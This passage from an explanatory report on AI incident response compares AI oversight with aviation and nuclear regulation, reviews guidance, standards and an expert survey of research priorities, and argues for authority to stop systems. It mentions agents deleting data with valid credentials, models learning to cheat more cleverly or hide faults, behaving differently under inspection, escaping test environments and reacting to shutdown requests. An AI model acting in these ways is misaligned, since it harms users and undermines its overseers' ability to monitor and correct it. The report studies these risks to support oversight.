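TechRadar points out two gaps in the guidance. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, yet about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare portal. Its list of what to monitor also leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. The writer's company works in security and so has an interest in the subject, but the PocketOS deletion supports the point about identity, since the agent did its damage with a valid token.

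Although the guidance is voluntary, National Law Review predicts that it will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Courts could then enforce it, but slowly, and only after someone with the means to sue has been harmed.

Official standards are still being developed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on cyber incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In Britain, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. It had not published them by early December, and the government describes them as "for discussion". The government has published four principles that it wants the G20 to adopt in 2027, including that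 people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Products can't be tested against that principle until someone specifies how quickly people must be able to do this, in which cases and how often.

### Trained engineers with steady funding

American reactor operators have to pass a licensing exam and requalify regularly. AI control has no equivalent qualification, so a company hiring someone to contain its agents, or to audit another company's, has to judge applicants itself.

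Practitioners in the field have some places to learn from one another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST now plans a permanent community to exchange lessons and run exercises, along with a group of organisations that will work on monitoring and containing agents. These mostly help people who already have jobs in the field. The field still lacks an agreed syllabus and a way for a hospital or a small software company to check that the engineer it is hiring knows the material.

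Workshop participants also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as happened at PocketOS. Training therefore has to cover the design of automatic safeguards as well as emergency response, with more emphasis on design.

The field's funding is growing but unsteady, because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. This is a bigger problem for an incident database than for a research paper, which keeps its value after the grant ends. A database that closed after three years couldn't show the long-term trends that would make it worth having. By contrast, American taxpayers have funded NASA's reporting system since 1976.

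### Authority to stop a system

After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US regulator let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had new training for their pilots. The regulator could both ground the plane and specify what had to change before it flew again.

This authority is becoming more formal inside AI companies. The October guidance recommends that companies automatically shut down the affected runs after an incident, pause similar agents and restart only when company leaders accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's training rules already give several senior people a veto, but they all work for the company, which loses money during a pause.

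Few governments can force a pause. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. That power covers models on the European market, but many of the 2026 incidents involved systems still in training or testing. California can impose fines, but its law on frontier models doesn't let the state halt one. At the federal level, MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, told companies about AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", which only assigns blame after the event. Hashim and Irwin mention an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, but it was still a bill in October.

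A regulator with strong legal powers can order a company to switch off its own servers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the parameters. The most important decision about such a model is therefore made before publication.

### What specialists would fund first

The most detailed survey of priorities comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate technical research areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The researchers chose the categories they knew about and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two questions:

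- **Importance:** would solving the area's main problems significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
- **Tractability:** would an extra $10 million over two years produce significant, measurable progress?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas and two lower-scoring areas relevant to control and interpretability. The figures in brackets show how many people rated each area.

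| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
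| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

The exact order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its score would have been 18.4 and it would have dropped to sixth. Nine people rated monitoring agents, so its fourth place is more reliable than the three places above it. The published top 15 is supposed to contain only areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but two of them average less than 4 on tractability. Most of the people invited had written papers on the areas in the list, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

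The broader pattern is more reliable. Six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous abilities, and theoretical work on machine learning ranked near the bottom. This suggests that specialists would start with measurement, the first requirement in the list above.

Several of the measures most relevant to the breaches of 2026 scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems averaged 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work probably needs larger programmes that last several years. For comparison, $10 million for each of the top 15 areas would cost $75 million a year, which the largest funder could easily afford.

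The survey covered only technical work on models and their immediate surroundings, so an incident-reporting scheme or a new regulator could not have come first. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a later ranking by the security company Irregular, covers some of what the survey left out. It describes the most cost-effective priorities as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices, and says the field lacks common tools of this kind. It finds that the most important priorities tend to need either action by large institutions or governments, or deep technical research.

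### Does the comparison hold?

An airliner design can stay in service for decades, so a pilot's report from 2010 may still prevent an accident today, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Unlike a reactor or a cipher, a model might also behave differently because someone is inspecting it. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, correcting one reported fault could make the next harder to find.

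According to National Law Review, the American agencies advise companies recovering from an incident during training not to reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Correcting an AI model could teach it to hide its faults, a risk engineers don't face when they repair an aircraft.

How quickly AI systems change is a choice, though part of the objection treats it as fixed. Aircraft designs change slowly partly because a manufacturer needs approval to alter a certified one. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to keep a model and its safeguards unchanged for a test period. Competition makes that difficult, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026.

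The objection is strongest against nuclear-style totals. An estimate of how often a model tries to escape its test environment applies only to that model, and a more capable successor may also find a way through a barrier that stopped earlier models. Companies can still use the method to find the chain of failures that contributes most to the risk, and that chain may change less often than the numbers.

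Long competitions, such as the one NIST ran for about three years to choose its cipher, have a similar problem. They could still work for parts that stay the same for longer, such as a sandbox or a permission system, and organizers could add each new model to the attackers as it appears.

Incident records can stay useful after models change, because many failures lie outside the model. According to TechRadar, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures and faults in the software around its models. Test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Developers could make the same mistake with next year's model.

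Independent testers are more necessary when models change fast, but they would need ongoing access, since a single visit would cover only one or two versions. Standards would last longest if they covered the system around a model, such as whether an agent can reach its own logs, rather than the model's score on a test it might recognise. The field would need trained engineers however fast models change.

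Authority to stop a system matters more when models change quickly, because people have less evidence in advance about how each one will behave. They have to be able to stop it by revoking its credentials and cutting off its network connections and power, because a model that reacts to its safeguards may also react to a request to shut down.
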